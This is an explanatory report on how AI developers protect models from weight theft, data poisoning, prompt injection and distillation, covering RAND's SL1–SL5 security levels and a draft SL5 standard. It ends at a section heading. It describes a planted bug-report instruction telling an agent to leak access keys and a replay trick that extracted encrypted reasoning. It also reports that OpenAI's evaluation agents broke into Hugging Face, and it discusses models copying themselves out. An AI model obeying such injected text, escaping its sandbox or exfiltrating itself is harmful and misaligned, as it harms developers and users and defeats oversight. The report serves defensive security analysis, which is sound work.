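# Securing AI systems inside the companies that build them: model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection and isolated training

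## Using AI for security and securing AI: the distinction

People use the phrase "AI security" for two different activities. Security for AI means protecting AI systems from attack, for instance from a thief who wants to copy a model or a saboteur who wants to corrupt it. AI for security means using AI to find flaws, detect intrusions and repair systems of any kind, most of which contain no AI. Companies that build advanced models do both, and news coverage often confuses the two.

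OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of using AI for security. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A defender can use that ability to find and fix flaws in its own software before an attacker finds them, as OpenAI has done with some of its own systems. Confidential computing is an example of securing AI. This hardware technique keeps data unreadable to outsiders even while a machine is processing it, and a developer can use it to stop someone who has broken into a server from copying the model that runs there.

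As AI models get better at security work, securing the models themselves becomes more important. A model that finds unknown flaws for a defender will also find them for someone who steals it. OpenAI wrote that Astra needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary guidance for industry, separates securing AI systems from using AI in cyber defence in its draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI. The profile's third focus area is thwarting attackers who use AI. NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which deals only with securing AI. The taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they occur, so tampering with a model's training is in a different category from tricking a finished model.

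Other documents put both kinds of work under one name. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is an agenda for the field from RAND, a US research institute, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. It ranks priorities drawn from a workshop and interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing for model weights, code and data, which is security for AI, came fourth in importance, just ahead of research on getting models to write more secure code, which is mostly AI for security. OpenAI's news page, *Security*, also covers both, with posts about Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, beside posts about outsiders trying to copy its models.

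### The developer's environment

Security for AI starts with identifying what to protect in the developer's environment, which consists of the data stores, machines, code, devices and software agents that a company uses to build and run its models. This environment is easiest to understand in the order in which a model is created.

The developer first collects text, code and images, much of it by automatically copying public web pages, and adds material that it licenses or pays people to write. Software then removes duplicates and low-quality material. Strangers have more influence at this stage than at any other, because anyone who can publish a web page can put material there that the developer may collect.

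The prepared data goes to the training cluster, a large group of specialised chips that work together as one machine. Training means giving the model a piece of data, measuring how wrong its prediction was, adjusting the model slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Each adjustment changes the model weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. People don't write these numbers by hand and can't reliably tell from them what the model will do.

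The cluster periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can resume after a hardware failure or return to an earlier version. Several nearly finished copies of a valuable model may therefore exist before the final one does. A checkpoint is an ordinary but very large file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring or filters. Moving data out of a protected system without permission is called exfiltration. The file's size helps defenders somewhat, because they can slow exfiltration with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a network in a given time.

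Before release, engineers test the model, and some tests require it to write and run programs. Engineers run these tests in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what code or an agent inside it can reach. They often build one with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates a workload from the physical computer and from other workloads. Most security barriers are meant to keep outsiders out, but a test sandbox must also contain the model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes network and access protections across all its research, more tightly confined execution, and regular automated security tests.

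When a model is finished, its weights are copied onto serving machines, which answer customers' requests. Those requests come from a chat application or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A popular model needs many serving machines, sometimes in data centres that another company owns, so releasing a model increases the number of places that hold a copy of its weights.

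The training pipeline depends on code repositories, which are shared stores of the programs that collect the data, run the training and configure the servers. Someone who can alter a repository can change what a model learns or where its checkpoints go. Staff reach the pipeline and its repositories from laptops and phones. An insider is someone whose job gives them legitimate access to the developer's systems, and an outsider who takes over an insider's laptop gains much of that access.

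Internal agents are the newest part of the environment. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or company accounts. To do engineering work, agents must be able to read repositories, open documents and run programs, so their permissions can come close to an employee's. Some of the people Gekker and colleagues consulted worry about the agents themselves, and studying cases in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it is fifth on the list of most cost-effective projects.

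### Theft, poisoning and prompt injection

Stealing a model's weights breaks confidentiality, the property that only authorised people can read something. The thief targets checkpoint storage or a serving machine, and may get there through a staff laptop or a repository. Finding a valuable file, gaining access to it and copying it out of the company is a familiar kind of attack in computer security, so the usual defences apply. These include encrypting the file, limiting who can open it, requiring physical login keys, logging every access and raising an alarm when a large transfer starts. RAND's scale, from SL1 to SL5, rates a developer's protection of its weights by how capable an attacker it can withstand.

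The fit is good but not perfect, because a bank can leave an old archive locked for years, whereas a serving machine needs the weights in usable form whenever it answers customers. Encryption in storage does not protect a copy in working memory. Confidential computing is meant to address that gap, as is another item in Gekker and colleagues' top ten, a tamper-resistant hardware module that would hold the weights.

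Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The material enters during data collection and alters the model's weights on the training cluster. This damages integrity, the property that nobody has altered a system without authority. The attacker may aim for a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. Testers who do not know the trigger can run the model for weeks and see nothing wrong.

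Ordinary security measures are less effective against data poisoning. The attacker may not need to break into anything, because the developer's own software fetches the poisoned page. Virus scanners look for harmful programs, but a poisoned document can be plain text. Access controls and digital fingerprints protect a data set from tampering once the developer has it, which is useful against insiders, but if the data was poisoned before it arrived, its fingerprint will still match. Poisoning is also harder to repair than a software flaw, which programmers can often fix by changing a few lines of code. The effect of poisoned data is spread across the model's weights, so the developer may have to find the bad data and train the model again.

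Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attack doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose an engineer asks an internal agent to summarise the week's bug reports, and one report, from a stranger, includes an instruction for any AI tool to paste the company's access keys into its reply. The agent receives the request and the report as one stretch of text, and it may act on both.

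Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally firm separation. Developers train them to give the user's instructions priority over text in a document, but training changes how often a model goes wrong and offers no guarantee. A firewall is little help, since the agent is authorized to open the report. Conventional security can still limit the damage by keeping access keys out of the agent's reach or by requiring a person to approve anything that leaves the company. Gekker and colleagues rank permission frameworks for agents third in importance, just ahead of confidential computing.

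One attack can also enable another. An injected instruction can start a model theft by sending an agent to checkpoint storage, and the alarms on that storage may not go off because the agent is an authorised tool.

### Distillation: copying a model without taking it

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The competitor sends many questions to the stronger model, the teacher, saves the responses, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar output. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI distinguishes a teacher's answers, its reasoning, and its judgments about which answers are better, all of which can serve as training data. By supplying judgments, the teacher can act as a reward model, the component that scores the student's attempts when the student learns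 by trial and error. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude this way, having it grade work against a rubric.

The student has its own weights and approximates the teacher's abilities, most closely in the areas the operator asked about. The teacher's weights never leave the serving machines. The operator is a customer, usually under a false name, who breaks the terms of use. Access controls on checkpoint storage therefore don't help, and the defence depends on the people who check accounts and monitor traffic.

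Companies have a commercial reason to object to distillation, the practice of training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. OpenAI adds a safety reason, which is that the student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. A student trained on harmless programming answers might pick up skills that work equally well for breaking into systems, and nothing would make it refuse to help with an attack.

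In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these firms had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The requests went through ordinary APIs, cloud providers, resellers whose systems obscure the user's identity, and a grey market of relay services known as "transfer stations". Teams cut costs by sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and when a provider blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically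 to another.

The agencies' warning lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the agencies date R1's release to early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. Later revisions of the DeepSeek models might explain the mismatch, or the agencies may have compiled the list carelessly. Either way, the GPT-5 entry cannot be evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

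The agencies advise providers to detect suspicious accounts and quietly alter the service they receive. In *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Help Net Security lists the warning signs: accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach maximum use almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act in sync. A provider can then vary its answers to a suspect, show less detailed reasoning, or send the suspect's requests to a weaker model, all without notice. Providers will sometimes misjudge an honest heavy user, who then pays for worse answers and never learns why. These measures may not fool the intended targets for long either, since the agencies report that the firms test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such changes.

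China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations on 9 September and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In May, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) had similarly objected to American talk of intellectual property theft, arguing that the whole industry accepts the method. The US agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. The remaining dispute is whether it becomes something like theft when a company does it in bulk, through disguised accounts and against the provider's terms.

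On 30 September OpenAI reported a narrower and more technical operation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators targeted protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model works through before it answers. OpenAI withholds these steps from customers, partly because they make such good training data. Tom's Hardware explains in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI's service sends the reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block. The program sends the block back with its next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it, but OpenAI keeps the decryption key. Without breaking the encryption, some operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write out the contents.

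OpenAI saw the first activity, at low volume, on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 requests that fitted the extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. Further investigation found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, and OpenAI had shut down the whole cluster by 28 July. At the peak, users averaged no more than about four requests each over two days. A request limit for each account would not have caught this activity, which is why the agencies emphasize comparing accounts.

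It is unclear how much the operators obtained. OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and, as Tom's Hardware points out, gave no success rate and did not name the models involved. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI but did not say how many of the users this attribution covers. CyberScoop found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to provide any, citing security (*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, 2026). Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

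The evidence that the method works is much stronger than the evidence about who used it. In early July, independent researchers tested the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by feeding a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and got it back as plain text. The same attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the findings. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of replaying Claude's reasoning in new sessions. Tom's Hardware, citing Anthropic's September report, gives a figure of almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Earlier in the year, Anthropic said it identifies the firms behind such campaigns from matching internet addresses, data attached to the requests, traces of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. OpenAI's attribution may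 rest on similar evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

OpenAI closed the path that let someone replay another user's encrypted reasoning, and it added checks that hold back output that might expose hidden steps. It later published test results in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Automated attackers that adapted to the defences recovered protected reasoning in an average of 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OpenAI ran both the attacks and the defences, however, and outside attackers may try methods that its automated ones did not. The test also covered only hidden reasoning, and anyone with an account can still collect the visible answers and train on them.

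### The dispute over the term

Distillation is on the agenda of American intelligence agencies largely because "AI security" is now prominent in policy in the sense of protecting leading developers from hostile states. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets out the strategic case. Export controls on advanced chips have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, and its government and developers are looking for ways around it, including smuggled chips and remote use of foreign hardware. On this view, a copied model is valuable because it carries the results of computing that the copier could not have done. A theft of weights is also permanent, because a company cannot recall a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password.

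The case for government involvement is that few companies can hold off a foreign intelligence service alone. Gekker and colleagues found strong support for this among the people they consulted, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as most important. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell services the agenda recommends, including security testing and audits, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. This conflict of interest matters less for the national strategy, which is a task for governments, than for the list of most cost-effective projects, where specifications for top-tier security testing rank second.

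The objection comes mainly from practitioners in adversarial machine learning, the study of ways to make models misbehave. They accept that developers should guard their weights, but object that the prominent meaning changes what security is supposed to protect, from the technology to the company that makes it. A developer could keep its weights perfectly safe and still sell a model that follows a hidden instruction in a hospital's email. Tighter protection of a few laboratories does not fix this, nor does it fix poisoned data or models on public download sites that run an attacker's code when someone loads them. These problems need different remedies and expertise, so money spent on keeping out foreign spies does little for the many organisations now connecting models to their own systems.

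Some of them also worry that once a government regards models as strategic assets, it will have reasons to want secrecy, its own access to the models, and development concentrated in a few places. They compare this with the 1990s, when governments sought built-in access to encrypted communications and critics replied that criminals would use the same access.

Much of the disagreement depends on comparing harms that nobody has measured well. Attacks on deployed systems happen often, but so far each has mostly hurt the organisation attacked. The theft of a leading model would be rare and could not be undone. People who expect models to become decisive for military power will prioritise preventing theft, while those who expect hospitals, banks and power grids to adopt models quickly, with their current weaknesses, have good reason to prioritise securing deployed systems.

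The two concerns are harder to separate inside an AI developer than the argument suggests, because a company that gives agents access to its own repositories and storage is running a deployed system where the weights are stored. A foreign intelligence service that wants those weights can try to break into the storage or, without stealing a password, plant instructions where an agent with access to the storage will read them.

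## RAND's five security levels and how OpenAI and Anthropic rate on them

Defences that stop a hobbyist with downloaded hacking tools from stealing a model's weights may not slow an intelligence service. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors published in May 2024, sorts attackers into five classes and describes the protection a developer needs against each. A standards group, former US officials and the press now use the resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at about level three.

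Nevo's team dealt only with the theft or copying of weights and left out data poisoning and most prompt injection. They chose weights because a finished model's weights contain the value of everything that went into making it. They cite training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimate that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture (the layout of its parts), which many employees need to know and an engineer can remember. RAND later extended the framework to research secrets such as architecture.

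### How RAND built the scale

The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and most of the others were security specialists from government and industry. The experts helped the team list ways an attacker might access a model's weights. A method made the list if the team found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for attacks that had never become public.

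The list has 38 methods in nine categories, and only five of the methods are specific to AI. One category is running unauthorised code, often through a flaw in ordinary software. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password manager company, which attackers breached through a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update. Another category is getting around the main security system, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. The physical methods range from planting a device (a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer) to armed break-ins. The human intelligence methods include bribery, extortion and getting the attacker's own candidate hired. The AI-specific methods include sending a model a request that makes the machine running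 the model execute the attacker's code.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND recorded the answers as scores from 1 to 5, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. The five classes run from amateurs (OC1, for "operational capacity") to the few operations that the most capable states care about most (OC5). These are the estimates for seven of the methods:

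| Method | OC1: amateur | OC2: lone professional | OC3: crime syndicate or insider | OC4: standard state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
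| Bribing staff | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting a candidate hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Reading leaked signals, such as radio emissions | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

An amateur with a few days and $1,000 has at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software that trains and runs models. A professional with several weeks and $10,000 has a somewhat better chance. The chance rises to at least 60% for a crime syndicate with ten experienced people, several months and $1 million. A routine operation by an intelligence agency falls in the same range, despite having ten times the staff and money. Developers therefore have reason to worry about crime syndicates exploiting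 these flaws, as well as foreign states.

Cutting a network off from the internet is one of the better defences on the list, because even a standard state operation has no more than a 40% chance of reaching an isolated network. But a top-priority operation still has a 60–80% chance, so isolation is not enough by itself at the highest level.

The estimates assume an average technology company with basic protection, unless the method is aimed at a particular defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain, so an 80% estimate does not mean an 80% chance of stealing a model. But each figure is for a single operation, and developers face many. If ten attackers each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

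The figures for the strongest attackers are also the least certain. The experts agreed more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do. RAND thinks its estimates for states may be too low, because most well-resourced state attacks never become public and some methods are surely unknown to defenders. By RAND's scores, a top-priority state operation has a better than 80% chance of succeeding with each of 20 of the 38 methods. Nine methods are feasible only for states (eight according to RAND's text), so a company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered them.

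### What each level requires

RAND matched each class of attacker with a level of protection. It generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method it addresses, then adjusted the lists of defences with the experts. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Resources of the attacker | Main additions |
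|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Regular software updates, multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, physical login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but legitimate access | Few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
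| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice for any technology company. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, the developer has to assume that an attacker may already have an employee's access. One defense is an interface that lets researchers run or adjust the model without handling the weights file, and returns only the results. Someone who steals a researcher's password can still misuse the model, but will find it much harder to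 steal.

At SL4 the developer stops relying on software at the most important points. An intelligence agency may hold many zero-days, flaws unknown to a product's maker, and can use one to switch off a limit that exists only in code. A limit built into hardware is harder to remove remotely. The independent layers also help, because an attacker who defeats one product should still face others with different weaknesses.

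RAND defines SL5 more tentatively than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers that level covers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Under its proposal, a developer could keep stored weights on an isolated network, but RAND knew of no finished way to meet SL5 while serving the model to customers over the internet.

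The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about egress limits, which some considered very effective and others useless and disruptive.

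When RAND released the report, it said the levels are guidelines and should not serve as a compliance regime. It also listed seven priorities that no leading developer had widely adopted but all could adopt within a year. They included keeping copies of model weights in a few monitored places, giving fewer people access, hiring outside testers and starting insider-threat programmes. Most of these belong to SL3 or below. The harder measures at SL5 needed a more detailed plan.

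### The first SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes a start on that plan. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 whose technical members include security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare. It is written as additions to a NIST catalogue of security controls, which high-security organisations already use.

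The draft covers model weights, research software, the data that enters a model and the outputs that leave it, and is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft. The group's main intended customer is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more and more of a model's value from using it internally, so it could keep the model away from the public internet.

The most valuable part of the design is the weight enclave, an isolated network that holds the weights and every machine that needs direct access to them. Each enclave occupies one site and sits inside a larger SL5 network, which is also isolated from the outside world but can link several sites over encrypted lines. Only tested code with a valid digital signature may run in an enclave, and engineers may not develop programs there. Experiments proposed by a model run in a restricted environment elsewhere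 on the SL5 network, which keeps new and possibly faulty code away from the weights.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, but only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out. The draft gives no figure because the right limit depends on the model's size and on how long a theft the developer is prepared to guard against. Staff must use encrypted drives to carry out anything that exceeds the limit.

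That rule could be a problem for developers who train one model across several data centres, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their design might make such training impossible. They speculate that for some kinds of training, the sites could exchange updates once a day by carrying drives between them. They also ask other experts whether encrypted long-distance lines could ever be safe enough to replace the drives.

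The building rules come from US government standards for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a barrier with no gaps, and windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones stay outside. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

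Electronics leak faint radio signals that a nearby attacker may be able to read, so the building needs shielding. Inside the enclaves, the racks of machines that process the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels (to one ten-billionth of their power) across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the racks need that much. This shielding is hard to add to a finished data centre, which is one reason for the early start.

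Secure chips may take the longest to obtain. An AI accelerator, the specialised chip that trains and runs models, works alongside an ordinary computer called the host. An attacker who controls the host may be able to read the accelerator's memory. The draft calls for accelerators that can block the host's access, decrypt data only inside the chip, encrypt what they send to one another and refuse unsigned code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor for some of this protection, and commercial chips are generally not designed to resist attacks on the chip itself. Even if the chip accepts only signed code, an attacker might arrange a series of approved operations that together leak the weights. Chip makers have to settle these features before they send a design to the factory, so a developer that wants them in 2029 needs to ask for them now.

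Staff are another long-term problem. The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. But a company cannot investigate people the way a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks will stop a determined state from placing or recruiting an insider. They suggest that classified contracts or new legislation might bring government help.

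The draft has other weak points. It requires developers to screen all outside data for poisoning and other attacks, but says no available method works reliably against a skilled opponent. It treats AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider, but leaves specific measures to later versions. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the group asks whether such a certificate is worth much. The acknowledgements name security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the group cautions that this does not mean they endorse the draft, and no developer has to follow it.

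### OpenAI and Anthropic at level three

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. Reuters could not verify the ratings, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

One named expert, Brianna Rosen, supports the ratings. Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither fully meets SL3 and that their security was far below what they would need against a state as capable as China. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a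 lot more". RAND thanked Neuberger, among other experts, for contributing to its 2024 report.

A developer that falls slightly short of SL3 may have a gap in its defences against insiders or organised crime, because SL3 is the first level that deals with either. The Greek news site Protothema explains the companies' rating as meaning that they can withstand conventional attacks but not advanced state espionage, which is a fair description of SL3 itself. The accounts in Protothema and Gupta do not identify the missing measures or the assessors, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies lack some paperwork or a serious defence.

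A single rating also hides how much a company's defenses vary. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker needs only one way in. And since every level includes the ones below, a company can have some measures from SL4 and still fail SL3. OpenAI may be in that position. The Ukrainian news site Babel, drawing on an earlier Financial Times report, said the company kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet, which resembles a measure RAND places at SL4. OpenAI also blocked unapproved outgoing connections, used fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and restricted who could discuss new projects. Staff working on the model o1, for instance, had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before talking about it in shared offices.

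Anthropic has publicly accepted most of the criticism. Gupta writes that the company admitted in its August risk report that its defences were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. It told the Financial Times that protecting the most advanced models was a national security problem that companies and governments had to address together, and that more investment was needed.

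According to the Israeli news site ynet, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and placed strict limits on the computers used for development. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company under pressure to release new models, but the delay does not show how much safer the weights are now, which depends on what the reassigned employees built and whether it works. An outside assessment before and after the delay would be better evidence.

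OpenAI gave less detail. According to Protothema, it told the Financial Times that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. OpenAI did not dispute the rating in its reply, as Protothema describes it. A company at any level from SL3 up could have several layers of protection, so the statement is weak evidence of which level OpenAI has reached.

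The report came two days after the NSA warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. The agency did not say what the discoveries were, and US officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. An intelligence service would have more reason to steal a model that could help break encryption. The warning may also affect the SL5 draft, which calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each line between sites. Using two suppliers protects against a fault in one company's product, but both devices could fail if they relied on the same mathematical method and someone broke it.

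None of this means that a state has stolen a leading model. Ynet found no evidence in the Financial Times report that Chinese hackers had taken either company's weights. RAND cited one earlier case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The public learned of those leaks because the models appeared online. But a spy agency would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, and RAND notes that advanced attackers often go undetected for years. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

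### Two objections to aiming for SL5

One objection to SL5 is that it could slow development. Rosen, who favours stronger protection, says that isolating systems, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access could all have this effect. Under the SL5 draft, engineers who now try an idea on the weights within minutes would have to wait for testing and approval, and they couldn't look anything up online from inside the network. If only one developer accepted these limits, it could fall behind a rival that might be less careful.

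Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, starts from the same concern about competition but argues nearly the opposite. He argues that secure data centres take years to build while models improve in months, so a country that waits for a dangerous model before building them will have nowhere safe to put it. Arnold thinks leading developers should be treated as strategic national assets and that rules that only require them to disclose their safety plans would not be enough. He also describes the opposing argument that companies already have strong reasons to protect their work and can innovate faster without heavy regulation.

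A rough calculation shows when those reasons would be strong enough. Suppose a theft would wipe out a developer's lead over its competitors. If the lead is *L* long and new security lowers the chance of theft by *p*, the security preserves an expected *p* × *L* of the lead. With a six-month lead and a 20-percentage-point reduction, that is 1.2 months, or about five weeks. A developer that cared only about its lead would refuse to delay training by six weeks for this, but would accept the delay if its lead were a year, because the security would then preserve about ten weeks.

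The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company acting in its own interest may choose too little security. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, such as attacks a thief could carry out with the model. Neuberger's call for requirements makes sense for that reason. A rule that applied to every leading developer would also keep careful ones from falling behind their domestic rivals, though not behind foreign competitors, which it wouldn't slow down.

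The Task Force's answer is that a developer can choose a suitable site, order shielding and press chip makers for better security now, but accept the daily restrictions only when a model is dangerous enough to need them. This deals well with the complaint about slower research but less well with the complaint about money, because somebody still has to pay for shielded buildings that may never hold such a model. The plan also assumes that the developer will recognise when the restrictions are needed, which may be difficult for a company in a close race.

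The other objection is that a thief might gain little. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If these open-weight models match the best closed ones within a few months, stealing a closed model gives the thief only a few months' lead, and spending billions to prevent that would be hard to justify. RAND accepts part of this reasoning, since it sees no value in guarding a particular copy of a model whose weights are already public.

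The argument is strongest for models already on sale. A thief inside the developer's network could take an unreleased model, perhaps long before an open equivalent appears. Closed models' lead over open ones may also depend partly on security. Several of the Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models publish open-weight models. If developers became better at preventing distillation, open models might fall further behind, which would make a stolen copy worth more.

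Getting a model a few months early could also become more valuable. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard for companies whose models can do much of the work of AI research. If such a model speeds up the development of its successor, a thief who gets it early may keep gaining ground instead of catching up once. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. Getting a model six months early could decide who leads for years if the effect is large, but if it is small, the open-weight objection remains strong and SL4 might be enough for most models.

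Together, the objections make a good case against putting every current model behind SL5 defences. They make a much weaker case against starting on the buildings and chips now, because that work cannot be hurried later and the models that would use the facilities do not exist yet. The SL5 draft already allows for this distinction by letting each developer decide which models are capable enough to need full protection.

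### What the law asks

The law so far requires less than SL5, and in vaguer terms. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not specify which attackers the protection must stop.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show compliance with the Act, is closer to RAND's approach. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to withstand. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. The first two correspond roughly to SL3. The third could include foreign intelligence services, but the code leaves much of that judgement to the company. The code also exempts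 any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download, which reflects a version of the open-weight objection.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from tampering or theft by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. The law covers the insiders that SL2 leaves out, but it does not specify how skilled or well funded an attacker the developer must be able to stop. A company could therefore comply by publishing and following a plan for SL3, even if it expected a foreign intelligence service to defeat those protections.

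## Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its systems

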